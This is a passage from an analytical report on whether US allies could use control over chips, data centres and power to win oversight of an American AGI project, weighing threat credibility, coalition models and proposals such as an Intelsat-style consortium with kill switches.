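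Closing a data centre would also do the host more direct economic harm than refusing an operation from a base. Spain turned away American bombers in 2026 without losing any business at Rota. The UAE would lose revenue and local AI services, and other investors would wonder whether their property was safe. The Abu Dhabi campus is central to the country's plan to depend less on oil. It is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Iran has threatened both. In response, the Emirati authorities plan to spread the later phases across the country, put some facilities underground and protect them with interceptors. Dispersal would make the computing harder for Iran to destroy, but the Emirati government could still switch it off as easily as before.

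The effect of a closure on American AI as a whole would depend on the share of computing lost. If a share *s* disappears and the total normally doubles every *T* months, then replacing it takes this many months of growth:

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

With *T* at nine months, losing 5 per cent would set the total back by about three weeks, and losing 10 per cent by about six. If every host country outside China closed its American data centres at once, and these held a fifth of the total, which is the upper limit, the setback would be about three months. The work itself would presumably suffer less if companies dropped the least valuable part of it.

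The Carnegie study makes a bolder claim for hosts, comparing them to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. It suggests that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could inflict "real costs" if it could credibly take that share offline. Three weeks of lost growth would do real harm, especially to a company that had concentrated its computing in that country. But for Washington, that harm would be small compared with giving a foreign government a say over AGI.

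### Whether scarce electricity would change this

That calculation assumes that American companies can keep adding computing at the usual pace, but they may not be able to. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that slow permits and congested grids at home are making the Gulf "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI. If shortages stretched the doubling time to 18 months, each of the setbacks above would be twice as large.

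The United States is short of power for new data centres. New power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two in 2000–2007. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power his company's biggest problem, and legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centres. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most attractive of ten countries for a new data centre, after the UAE. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth.

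The Gulf's capacity to host data centres is also limited, however. Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of American output. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Gulf would probably never have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres, according to the Epoch AI newsletter, which also cites research showing that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

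American companies can also pay for power from outside the grid. OpenAI brought the first part of its Abilene site online in 13 months, partly by using on-site gas turbines. Electricity is such a small part of a data centre's costs that, by the Carnegie estimate, opening a year earlier would be worth paying double the American price. Higher prices cannot immediately increase the supply of turbines, though, and GE Vernova, a large manufacturer, has sold out through 2028.

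If CNAS is right that chips are now a tighter limit than electricity, a host government would have limited leverage from threatening to cut a data centre's power, because the power is easier to replace than the chips inside. The host would gain more by refusing to let the chips leave than by turning them off, but keeping them would look much more like theft and would invite a harsher American response.

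The top laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI chips, so at least for now they could also rent more to replace any they lost. Epoch AI expects that they may use a much larger share within a few years, which would make a lost site harder to replace.

Even if electricity were scarce in the United States, no single host would be indispensable. If American projects are delayed by a year, the Carnegie model ranks the UAE, Finland, Canada and India ahead of the United States. A company turned away by one of them could build its next data centre in another, much as the 1973 airlift went through Portugal when other hosts refused.

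## When a threat to refuse is credible

A threat to refuse chips or electricity would work only if Washington believed the ally would carry it out and keep it up. Washington would have reason to doubt this, because the refusal would harm the ally as well as the United States. Two bodies of theory, one about threats in general and the other about countries that control a vital point in an economic network, help explain when such a threat is believable.

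### Threats that demand action

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. A deterrent threat aims to stop somebody from starting something, and whoever makes it can set it up and wait. A compellent threat aims to make somebody act. The side making it usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side complies, so it needs a form of pressure it can bear for that long.

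An ally that demanded oversight of an American AGI project would be attempting compellence, because Washington would have to change how it runs a project already under way.

Schelling observed that a threat can succeed even if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener. A pedestrian can stop a lorry by walking in front of it, provided the driver believes the pedestrian will not step back. An army can create the same belief by burning the bridge behind it, so that the enemy knows it cannot retreat. A government could do something similar by writing its refusal into law, or by promising voters so firmly to refuse that it would fall if it backed down.

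This account's main weakness is that it treats a commitment as something a government either has or lacks. The other side sees only signs of commitment, and a government may sacrifice a lot to display them and still be bluffing. A parliament can also repeal its own laws. Washington would have to estimate how likely the ally was to hold out, and it might be wrong.

### Control of a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why some countries have so much to withhold. Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because new users prefer to join where many others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

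One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. Its headquarters are near Brussels, but the European Union has controlled it only when all member states agreed on sanctions, and even then at American urging. The EU had no agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office and split financial regulation among many bodies. The Dutch government is better equipped to use ASML as leverage, since it already licenses the company's exports.

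Farrell and Newman thought only the United States and a couple of others, mainly the EU and increasingly China, could exploit hubs this way, though other states might be able to disrupt them.

The most relevant criticism comes from Dylan, who concludes from the ASML case that owning a hub is not enough. He proposes three requirements for a middle power. The larger power must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from the refusal than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for a while.

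The requirement about losses seems mistaken. Schelling's pedestrian would lose far more in a collision than the lorry driver, yet still stops the lorry. Neither government needs to know which of them would suffer more from a refusal. The ally should compare its own losses with what it would suffer by giving way, and Washington should compare its losses with what it would give up by accepting oversight.

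### The two conditions

Suppose an ally has demanded oversight by a certain date and threatened to withhold something until it gets it. The date passes and Washington has not agreed. The ally will carry out its threat only if it prefers refusing to yielding at that moment:

*pV* − *C* − *qR* > −*B*

The left side is what the ally expects from refusing, and the right side is what it suffers by backing down. Washington, for its part, will accept oversight only if the expected cost of the refusal exceeds what it gains by acting unchecked:

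*huL* > *G*

The table defines the symbols and gives each an invented value, in billions of dollars where it is an amount.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that refusing wins the demand | 0.6 |
| *V* | What oversight is worth to the ally | 50 |
| *C* | What the refusal itself costs the ally, such as lost sales | 10 |
| *q* | Chance that Washington punishes the ally | 0, then 0.75 |
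| *R* | Harm the punishment does to the ally | 40 |
| *B* | What the ally loses by backing down, at home and in reputation | 5 |
| *h* | Washington's estimate of the chance that the ally refuses and holds out | 0.8, then 0.1 |
| *u* | Fraction of the American loss that substitutes cannot make good | 1 |
| *L* | What the United States would lose if it had no substitutes | 100 |
| *G* | What the United States gains by acting unchecked | 60 |

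If the ally expects no reprisal, it expects to gain 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 by refusing, compared with losing 5 by backing down. Washington expects to lose 0.8 × 1 × 100 = 80 if the ally refuses, more than the 60 it would gain by acting unchecked, so it accepts oversight.

Now suppose Washington lets the ally know it will probably retaliate, so *q* rises to 0.75. The expected punishment is 0.75 × 40 = 30, and refusing is now worth 30 − 10 − 30 = −10. The ally would rather back down and lose 5. Washington can work this out, so it lowers its estimate of *h* to 0.1. Its expected loss from a refusal falls to 10, far below 60, so it goes ahead without oversight even though it needs the ally's chips as much as before.

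In the Iran war, *u* and *R* were both high for Saudi Arabia and both low for Spain, so each ally had only one of the two advantages.

An ally could try to make its threat credible again by making it harder for itself to back down. If it staked so much on the demand that it would lose 15 by backing down, it would again prefer to refuse and lose 10. But this helps only if Washington notices and believes the commitment. Otherwise the ally has committed itself to a refusal that it expects will leave it worse off.

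The arithmetic leaves out what the United States would lose from a reprisal, and that loss is one reason *q* is rarely 1. The United States kept its destroyers at Rota, for example, because it wanted them there. The arithmetic also treats *C* as fixed, but an ally that withholds chips loses sales every month, so it may be able to sustain a refusal for three months but not for a year.

### What one defector can do

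The fraction *u* depends on how many suppliers refuse. Suppose the United States buys 90 units of a part each month, 30 from each of three allied countries, and each country could make up to 80.

| Countries refusing | Units the others can deliver | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | None |
| Two | 80 | 11% |
| Three | 0 | 100% |

One defector therefore reduces the shortfall from the whole supply to about a ninth of it. With *L* at 100, the loss to the United States falls from 100 to 11. The defector also gains a lot, because it sells 80 units instead of 30, probably at a higher price, and earns Washington's gratitude, so each member of the coalition would like to be the one that defects.

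Coalitions are also less reliable than their members. If each of the three countries independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding out, the chance that all three do is only 51 per cent. The expected American loss, including the small loss when exactly two hold out, is about 55, which is less than the 60 that Washington gains by acting unchecked. A single supplier of the whole amount, with the same 80 per cent chance of holding out, would have imposed an expected loss of 80.

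Farrell and Newman make the same point about networks. States that share control of a network's hubs may have to coordinate before they can use them as leverage, and a market with many suppliers, such as oil, has no single point to control. Data centres and air bases resemble the three suppliers in the table because one host can often replace another, as Lajes did in 1973.

With leading AI chips, by contrast, a single refusal could be enough. If three countries each controlled one stage of production and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 99 per cent. But Washington could direct all its reprisals at a country that refused alone, and the other suppliers would have reason to join in the pressure because their own sales would have stopped. Even here, another supplier at the same stage may weaken a refusal by continuing to sell. If South Korea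 withheld memory, Micron would still be making some, though a factory already running at full capacity cannot quickly make more.

In both arrangements, the coalition needs a way to compensate members that the United States punishes. In the worked example, the ally expected to lose 10 by refusing and 5 by yielding, so it would refuse if partners promised it a little over 5. Two partners could split that equally, at a little over 2.5 each. They would have to offer more to a member that could profit by defecting, and Washington could respond by increasing the punishment.

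The promise of compensation is hard to believe for the same reason as the threat it supports, because once the United States has punished one member, the others would save money by leaving it to cope alone. The promise would be more believable if members paid into a common fund beforehand. Such a fund could cover the Netherlands' losses from tariffs, but it could not have given Saudi Arabia interceptors during a war.

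### Whether a refusal bites in time

A refusal must also take effect before the United States reaches the goal in dispute. It can affect an air operation within hours, as it did when Saudi Arabia closed its bases to the Hormuz escorts. An invasion takes weeks to prepare, which gives the United States time to adapt, as it did after the Turkish vote in 2003.

Even a total chip cut-off would take about nine months to leave the stock of chips at half its expected size, and AI models could improve a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest estimates by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate,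 it would grow more than fivefold in nine months, although a cut-off might itself slow the trend.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

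The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

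Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in December 2027. A year-long cut-off of all chips is estimated to cause a delay of 4 to 12 months, so if the allies began one at the start of 2027, AGI would arrive between April and December 2028. If they spent the first half of the year organising the coalition, the cut-off would have been in force for only six months by December. Governments that wanted to use chips as leverage would therefore have to agree on a cut-off very soon.

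How much a cut-off would delay AI depends on whether research can keep accelerating without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that computing limits research. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and some new methods may only work at a scale that a fixed supply of computing couldn't support. If computing becomes a bottleneck only later, a cut-off would do most of its damage then, perhaps just as AI was taking over the research.

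Others doubt that AI is advancing as fast as these forecasts suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

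The trend in METR's own tests looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This does not address Naam's objection that the tests are unlike real research. If progress in real research is as slow as he believes, the allies have more time than the AI Futures Project's dates imply.

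A believable threat could also work before any shortage began. Washington can calculate how many chips it would lack in nine months, and it might make concessions to avoid that. But if officials expected to reach AGI before the shortage arrived, they could ignore the threat and use the chips they had.

Schelling saw advantages in slow pressure. A landlord who cuts off the water and electricity will usually get a tenant to leave without a fight, because nothing dramatic happens on any one day. A chip cut-off might likewise avoid provoking an immediate, drastic reprisal, but the allies, unlike the landlord, could not wait for the pressure to work.

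### What a demand for oversight needs

Schelling described a case in which withholding supplies from an ally worked. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley, a part of northern Italy that France intended to annex. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French, who depended completely on those supplies, withdrew.

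Truman's demand was unusually easy to meet and to check. De Gaulle knew what he had to do, anyone could see whether the French army was still in the valley, and Truman had said supplies would resume once it left. If allies demanded oversight of an AGI project, it would be harder to specify what the United States had to do, to verify compliance, and to commit to ending the refusal in return.

An ally would first have to notice when the United States broke its word. A foreign ministry has little hope of judging a project from outside if even experts working inside a company with its consent cannot be certain what they are seeing. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its assessment, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions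 about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It said much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that such opacity is a lasting feature of AI, and that even people with full access to a model may not be able to explain its behaviour. Drug regulators face a similar problem. They often approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, but require trials, records and monitoring after it goes on sale. Tran expects AI oversight to rely on audits, certification and disclosure in the same way. This would give influence to whoever runs the checks, possibly including countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India.

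Procedures appeal to an ally because a breach is easy to see. The ally can tell whether its inspectors got into the building on Monday or whether a promised report arrived on time, even if it cannot tell whether a model is safe. But the United States could admit the inspectors to one project and do the important work in another.

The demand must also be specific. Schelling noted that "Do nothing" is simple, whereas "Cooperate" is open-ended. If allies asked for "meaningful oversight", each side could claim to be in the right. Washington would have something definite to accept if they instead asked for named inspectors with access to test results before each new model goes into use, starting on a fixed date. Without a date, Washington could keep promising to comply, but the date must allow enough time to arrange secure rooms and security clearances.

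Finally, the allies must be ready to stop once the United States complies. Schelling argued that every threat needs a matching assurance. If someone tells you to move back a mile or be shot, you have no reason to move unless you believe he will not then demand a second mile. American officials would worry that allies who had won the right to inspect would next ask for a veto. A coalition would struggle to give this assurance, because some members might want more than others, and any of them could start a new dispute.

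Oversight also takes much longer to carry out than a withdrawal from a valley. Schelling warned against such a mismatch in Vietnam, where the United States could not usefully demand six months of quiet from the Vietcong through a six-week bombing campaign. He wrote that in such cases the side applying pressure needs a pledge, a hostage, or a threat it can resume. The allies could resume a chip cut-off if Washington later expelled the inspectors, but each month of deliveries in the meantime would give the project more chips to use during the new cut-off.

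### Leverage that shrinks

An ally's leverage may also shrink as AI improves. More capable AI could help American companies design their own lithography machines, build factories and find new materials, which would reduce *u*. It could also do some of the work for which the United States relies on foreign intelligence services. As AGI came closer, controlling it without foreign interference would probably become more valuable, which would raise *G*. The harm from reprisals, *R*, would rise too if allied economies came to depend on American models that Washington could switch off.

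This would happen gradually, because AI can design a factory much faster than anyone can build one. Dylan expects ASML to become a more important bottleneck as demand for computing grows, which would increase *L* at first. Dutch leverage might therefore keep growing for a few years and then fall. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AGI is that many years away.

Allies would also tend to lose the leverage sooner if they used it. Farrell and Newman observed that states look for ways to depend less on a network when they fear being cut off from it. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. A threat from the Netherlands would give American engineers a strong reason to start replacing ASML, with help from their AI models.

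The usual reply is that allies should bargain now, while Washington still needs them, for an agreement that will bind it later. Governments do sometimes tie their own hands in this way. Schelling described American alliances as a process of giving up options that the United States might find too tempting in an emergency, so that friends and enemies would believe its promises. An oversight agreement could do the same if breaking it would be expensive. With *K* as the cost of breaking it, the United States would keep the agreement as long as

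*huL* + *K* > *G*

Once AI has made the allies' supplies unnecessary, *u* is close to zero and *K* has to exceed *G* by itself. A breach might lead to lawsuits, resignations, a fight with Congress and the distrust of other governments. These consequences could be considerable, but a president might value sole control of AGI more than avoiding all of them.

Recent history gives some reason for pessimism. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that his predecessor had made with Iran in 2015. The sanctions he reimposed fell heavily on foreign companies, and European governments that had helped negotiate the agreement protested in vain. The Senate had never approved it as a treaty, which made it easier to leave. An agreement written into American law would be harder to abandon, though a president could still obstruct it and Congress could repeal it.

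An agreement that Washington eventually broke could still be useful if Washington broke it early. Allied inspectors who lost their access a year before AGI could warn their governments while the project still needed new chips. If the inspectors lost it only a month before, nothing the allies could still withhold would take effect in time.

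## Proposals to give allies a hold over an American AGI project

Several writers have proposed arrangements, none yet put into practice, to hold the United States to its promises even after it could manage without allied chips. The proposals differ in how much they would require of the United States and in what the allies could take away if it broke the agreement.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed design. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for very advanced AI. The design is based on Intelsat, the body that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, where members' votes were proportional to their investment.

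The AGI project would have nine founding members, the United States and eight allies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be founders because the Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founders because the chip industry cannot do without them, which in the author's view gives them "hard power" over AI. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan is the supplier whose refusal would reduce deliveries of new AI chips soonest.

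The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and members would ban the largest training runs anywhere else. Governments and companies would own shares in it.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Such decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model and when to release it for others to copy. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, although a general policy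 on scaling up safely would need a two-thirds vote.

The allies' power comes almost entirely from the rule about founders. Their 15 per cent of the votes could not block anything, but six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four founders could block it. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those votes lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and only the founders' rule would restrain it.

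The author also proposes physical safeguards in case Washington ignored the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could disable the data centres. "If technically feasible", the model would also be encrypted and split among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to reassemble it. That condition may be hard to meet, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the computer might then copy it.

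A small group of democracies would form a coalition, then negotiate together to get Washington to sign. They could offer to share the costs and guarantee chip supplies. They could also threaten to withhold chips and EUV machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or build their own. According to the proposal, these threats might not need to be very believable, because the terms leave the United States in charge of most things.

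The author calls the note a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and favours such a project only tentatively. The main worries are that decisions would be slow and bureaucratic, and that concentrating so much power in one project would be dangerous.

### A partnership that Washington would run

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership that would bind the United States much less. Allied governments and companies would jointly pay for computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield considered several ways for the members to vote, but expected Washington to reject them all because they risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The US government would therefore make the decisions, after notifying or consulting its partners. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by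 American security agencies.

With no votes and no data centres of their own in the project, the allies could only complain or leave. If they left, they would withdraw their money, chips, researchers and electricity, and could put these into a rival project without the United States. Belfield thinks this would at least slow an American-only project relative to China's. But he calls it "very much a second-best alternative" and doubts that it is credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China. He also doubts that they could defend themselves, or that Britain and France would extend their nuclear protection to East Asia.

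The partners would pay for one generation of chips at a time, every year or two, which would give them regular chances to refuse. But the last chance would come before AGI, and once the United States had AGI, it might not need another round of funding. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. The United States gave them no part in its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war, and they could hardly take back what their scientists had already contributed.

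Belfield's argument also relies on the assumption that progress depends mainly on ever more computing power. He says major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his proposals. Jared Kaplan says such improvements have since become the main source of progress.

### Chips in return for access

Later in 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, Forethought's newsletter published a plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe. The plan starts from the fear that the United States will develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and will then no longer need these countries.

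Under this plan, the allies would keep supplying chips. In return, their companies could use frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of the American military. If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. To stop Washington from backing out once it had superintelligence, they would also demand kill switches on American data centres, and could destroy the data centres if Washington cut off their access.

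As a fallback, the allies would demand that developers build superintelligence to refuse any order to crush another country. Until then, they could ask to see the written rules that govern how AI behaves in the American government.

The author has serious doubts about much of this. Selling chips to China instead of America is well outside what governments would consider today. The fallback would bind the United States only if no American could retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing over military and political power, which Americans might reasonably find "insane". Checking such a promise would be like predicting who would win a civil war. The author also admits that a world with several strong powers might see more wars and more reckless races, and that alerting the middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its arrival.

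Timing is also a problem, because the allies would be making their largest demand when they had the least leverage. The author expects the demand for kill switches to become realistic only late, once governments understand what AGI would mean, but warns that the allies lose leverage the longer they wait.

### Smaller and larger demands

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) proposes using leverage over chipmaking for a much smaller demand, access to American chips. The European Union, Canada and Australia would build their own frontier AI laboratory, which would cost about $500 billion over four years and need around three million advanced American chips. If Washington blocked the chips, they would withhold EUV machines and raw materials, in what Leicht calls a "coercion shield".

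Washington would only have to keep allowing exports, and Leicht expects it to do so because it would not take the European project seriously. Nvidia would also lobby for the exports, since it wants the customers and needs the machines. Leicht still calls the shield a highly risky bet. He doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, and he expects the United States to try to buy off any that did. Even if the shield worked, it would give allies their own AI but no say over the American one.

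*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes the much larger demand that every country stop developing superintelligence and accept inspection. Member countries would jointly penalise those that refused, starting with export controls and ending with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Acting together would spread any retaliation across all of them.

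The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The chip-supplying democracies would need India or many smaller countries to reach the population threshold, because the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. According to the proposal, even total isolation might fail if a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach.

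### Access is not oversight

An ally with access to an American model can use it and learn something by testing it. But even access to every released model on perfect terms would give the ally no oversight, because it would not know what an American laboratory was training next.

Access to models is easier to grant, because it brings American companies customers without reducing Washington's control. Allies have also mostly sought access. Chatham House advised middle powers to trade their specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the debate among the large Western economies had shifted from safety pledges to who could use the strongest models and whether governments could switch them off.

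The American order that month barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how little warning users might get. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the US-led chip supply pact Pax Silica, defended the brief restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). Leicht thinks officials never seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, allied leverage could not have restrained them, because they would not have weighed the threat before acting.

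In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht also advises allies to bargain with AI companies instead of Washington. Allies would host data centres in return for access to any model on sale in America. The companies would then have a reason to lobby against a cut-off. But such a contract would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

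There seems to be no public record of a government making chip supplies conditional on access to American models, let alone on oversight of them. South Korea's negotiations with Washington were about investment and tariffs. Seoul secured a promise of chip tariffs no worse than its competitors', according to *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026). In July, six weeks after the cut-off, South Korean companies agreed to partnerships worth $950 billion with large technology firms, according to *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung met the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI in San Francisco that week. The meetings would have been a good opportunity to ask for guaranteed access, and he may have done so in private.

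### Switches that disable data centres

Forethought credits the AI Futures Project with the idea of kill switches on American data centres. That group's "Plan A" is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. Each country would hold switches over computing that the other had built under the agreement, so that neither could gain by breaking it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

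The two superpowers threaten each other, and each has nuclear weapons to deter the other from retaliating. Allies, by contrast, would be threatening a country that protects them. Forethought's newsletter recommends that middle powers keep their nuclear forces for this kind of reason, but only Britain and France have any.

A switch would take effect immediately, unlike a chip cut-off, which is weak because it works with a delay. If the allies in the Intelsat design shut down the half of the computing on their own soil, the project would have to double what remained, which would take about nine months at the recent pace. If they disabled the American half too, work would stop until Washington took over chips from private companies.

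If any ally could use the switch alone, Washington would have to trust eight foreign governments not to make a mistake. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of using it by accident or after being deceived, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 8 per cent a year. If all eight had to agree, Washington could prevent its use by winning over one of them.

Forethought's rule for decrypting the model avoids both problems. Washington would need five of eight allies to agree before it could use the model, so four refusals would stop it. If each ally independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least four refused. A boycott by interchangeable suppliers is far less reliable, because Washington would have to win over only one of them.

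The most serious objection is that a switch could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent. As AGI came close, American officials would fear that an ally was about to use the switch, and might disconnect it or seize the site. The allies would know this and might act first. Hackers or a hostile government might also take control of the switch. Defenders can reply that other countries could already attack data centres with missiles or malicious software, and that an agreed procedure is safer. This reply is more convincing when applied to China, which might really attack, than to Canada or the Netherlands.

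A switch that only cuts the power is less dangerous, because the allies could turn the machines back on once Washington complied. But American engineers could also reconnect the machines. Destroying the chips would be irreversible, so it would leave the allies nothing further to threaten. In the Intelsat design, it would also destroy their own investment. The threat is a little more believable in the newsletter plan, where the allies would use the switch only after losing access to the models.

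### Turning to China

A country that refuses to supply American companies needs another source of advanced AI. According to the newsletter plan, China is the only one available, and the threat to turn to it must be real to win concessions from Washington.

China has much less computing power than the United States. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It projects that if Washington relaxed its controls, the American lead would be 7:1 in 2027 and between 3:1 and 5:1 by 2030. If Washington enforced strict controls, the lead would be 12:1 in 2027 and between 5:1 and 17:1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China could make.

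In November the United States also restricted Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, so China might struggle to supply both its own users and several large new partners.

Chinese models may still be good enough for much ordinary work. ORF Middle East argues that those with freely downloadable weights already meet most business needs at a fraction of the American price. An ally can use these models without making a deal with Beijing, but it would probably run them on American chips, as many data centres already do (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). These models would also not satisfy an ally that needed the best models for its defence.

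The allies could offer China far more than it could offer them. Suppose the United States starts with seven times China's computing power, the two countries' combined total doubles every nine months, and every new chip goes to China. China would catch up in about seven months. If the American lead were 12 to one, it would take about eight. The allies could not redirect all the chips, because Nvidia's designs are American and the factories depend on American equipment. Taiwan would also have to strengthen the country that threatens to invade it. But Washington would see even a partial shift as the allies changing sides.

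Washington is already discouraging smaller steps in that direction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

Helping China could also be worse than the harm the allies wanted to prevent. An ally that feared unchecked American power might face unchecked Chinese power instead, with even less hope of inspecting the laboratories. Forethought responds that allies should help the United States win and turn to China only if Washington denies them what they need for their own security. The threat is coherent when allies demand access but makes little sense when they demand oversight, because nobody has suggested that Beijing would offer any.

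### How the designs compare

None of the designs clearly meets every condition for a credible threat.

| Design | Could allies see a breach? | Would refusal hurt in time? | Would they stay united? | Could they bear reprisals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Often, since they host half the data centres | Yes, if the switches work | Four of the eight are enough to block | Doubtful for Japan and South Korea |
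| US-run partnership | Only what Washington tells them | Only while it needs the next round of chips | Washington could make each a separate offer | Doubtful, in Belfield's own view |
| Chips for access | Yes if service stops; hardly, if they get weaker models | Slowly through chips, at once through switches | Each could seek its own access | Harder the more they rely on American AI |
| Allied laboratory | Yes, when chip exports stop | Slowly | Uncertain without Japan and South Korea | Perhaps, if the EU holds firm |
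| Joint trade penalties | Only with working inspections | Probably not late in a race | Penalties start automatically for all | Better, because members share the cost |

The Intelsat design works best because it gives the allies a hold on the project itself. Its safeguards would not fully stop Washington from building AGI elsewhere, however. The draft treaty requires approval only for training runs above 10^27 operations, and Anthropic used less than a tenth of that for most of its 2026 models. Members could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more data centres.

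They would also have to find the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The world has about 40 million H100-equivalents, so 600,000 would remain untraced. If one developer gathered them all and ran them at 40 per cent of capacity, they could perform 10^26 operations in five days and 10^27 in seven weeks. This is a worst case, because the untraced chips would probably belong to many owners. The technology for monitoring activity inside data centres would also take one to two years to prepare, which could be too late if AGI arrives by the end of 2027.

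### Whether Washington would agree

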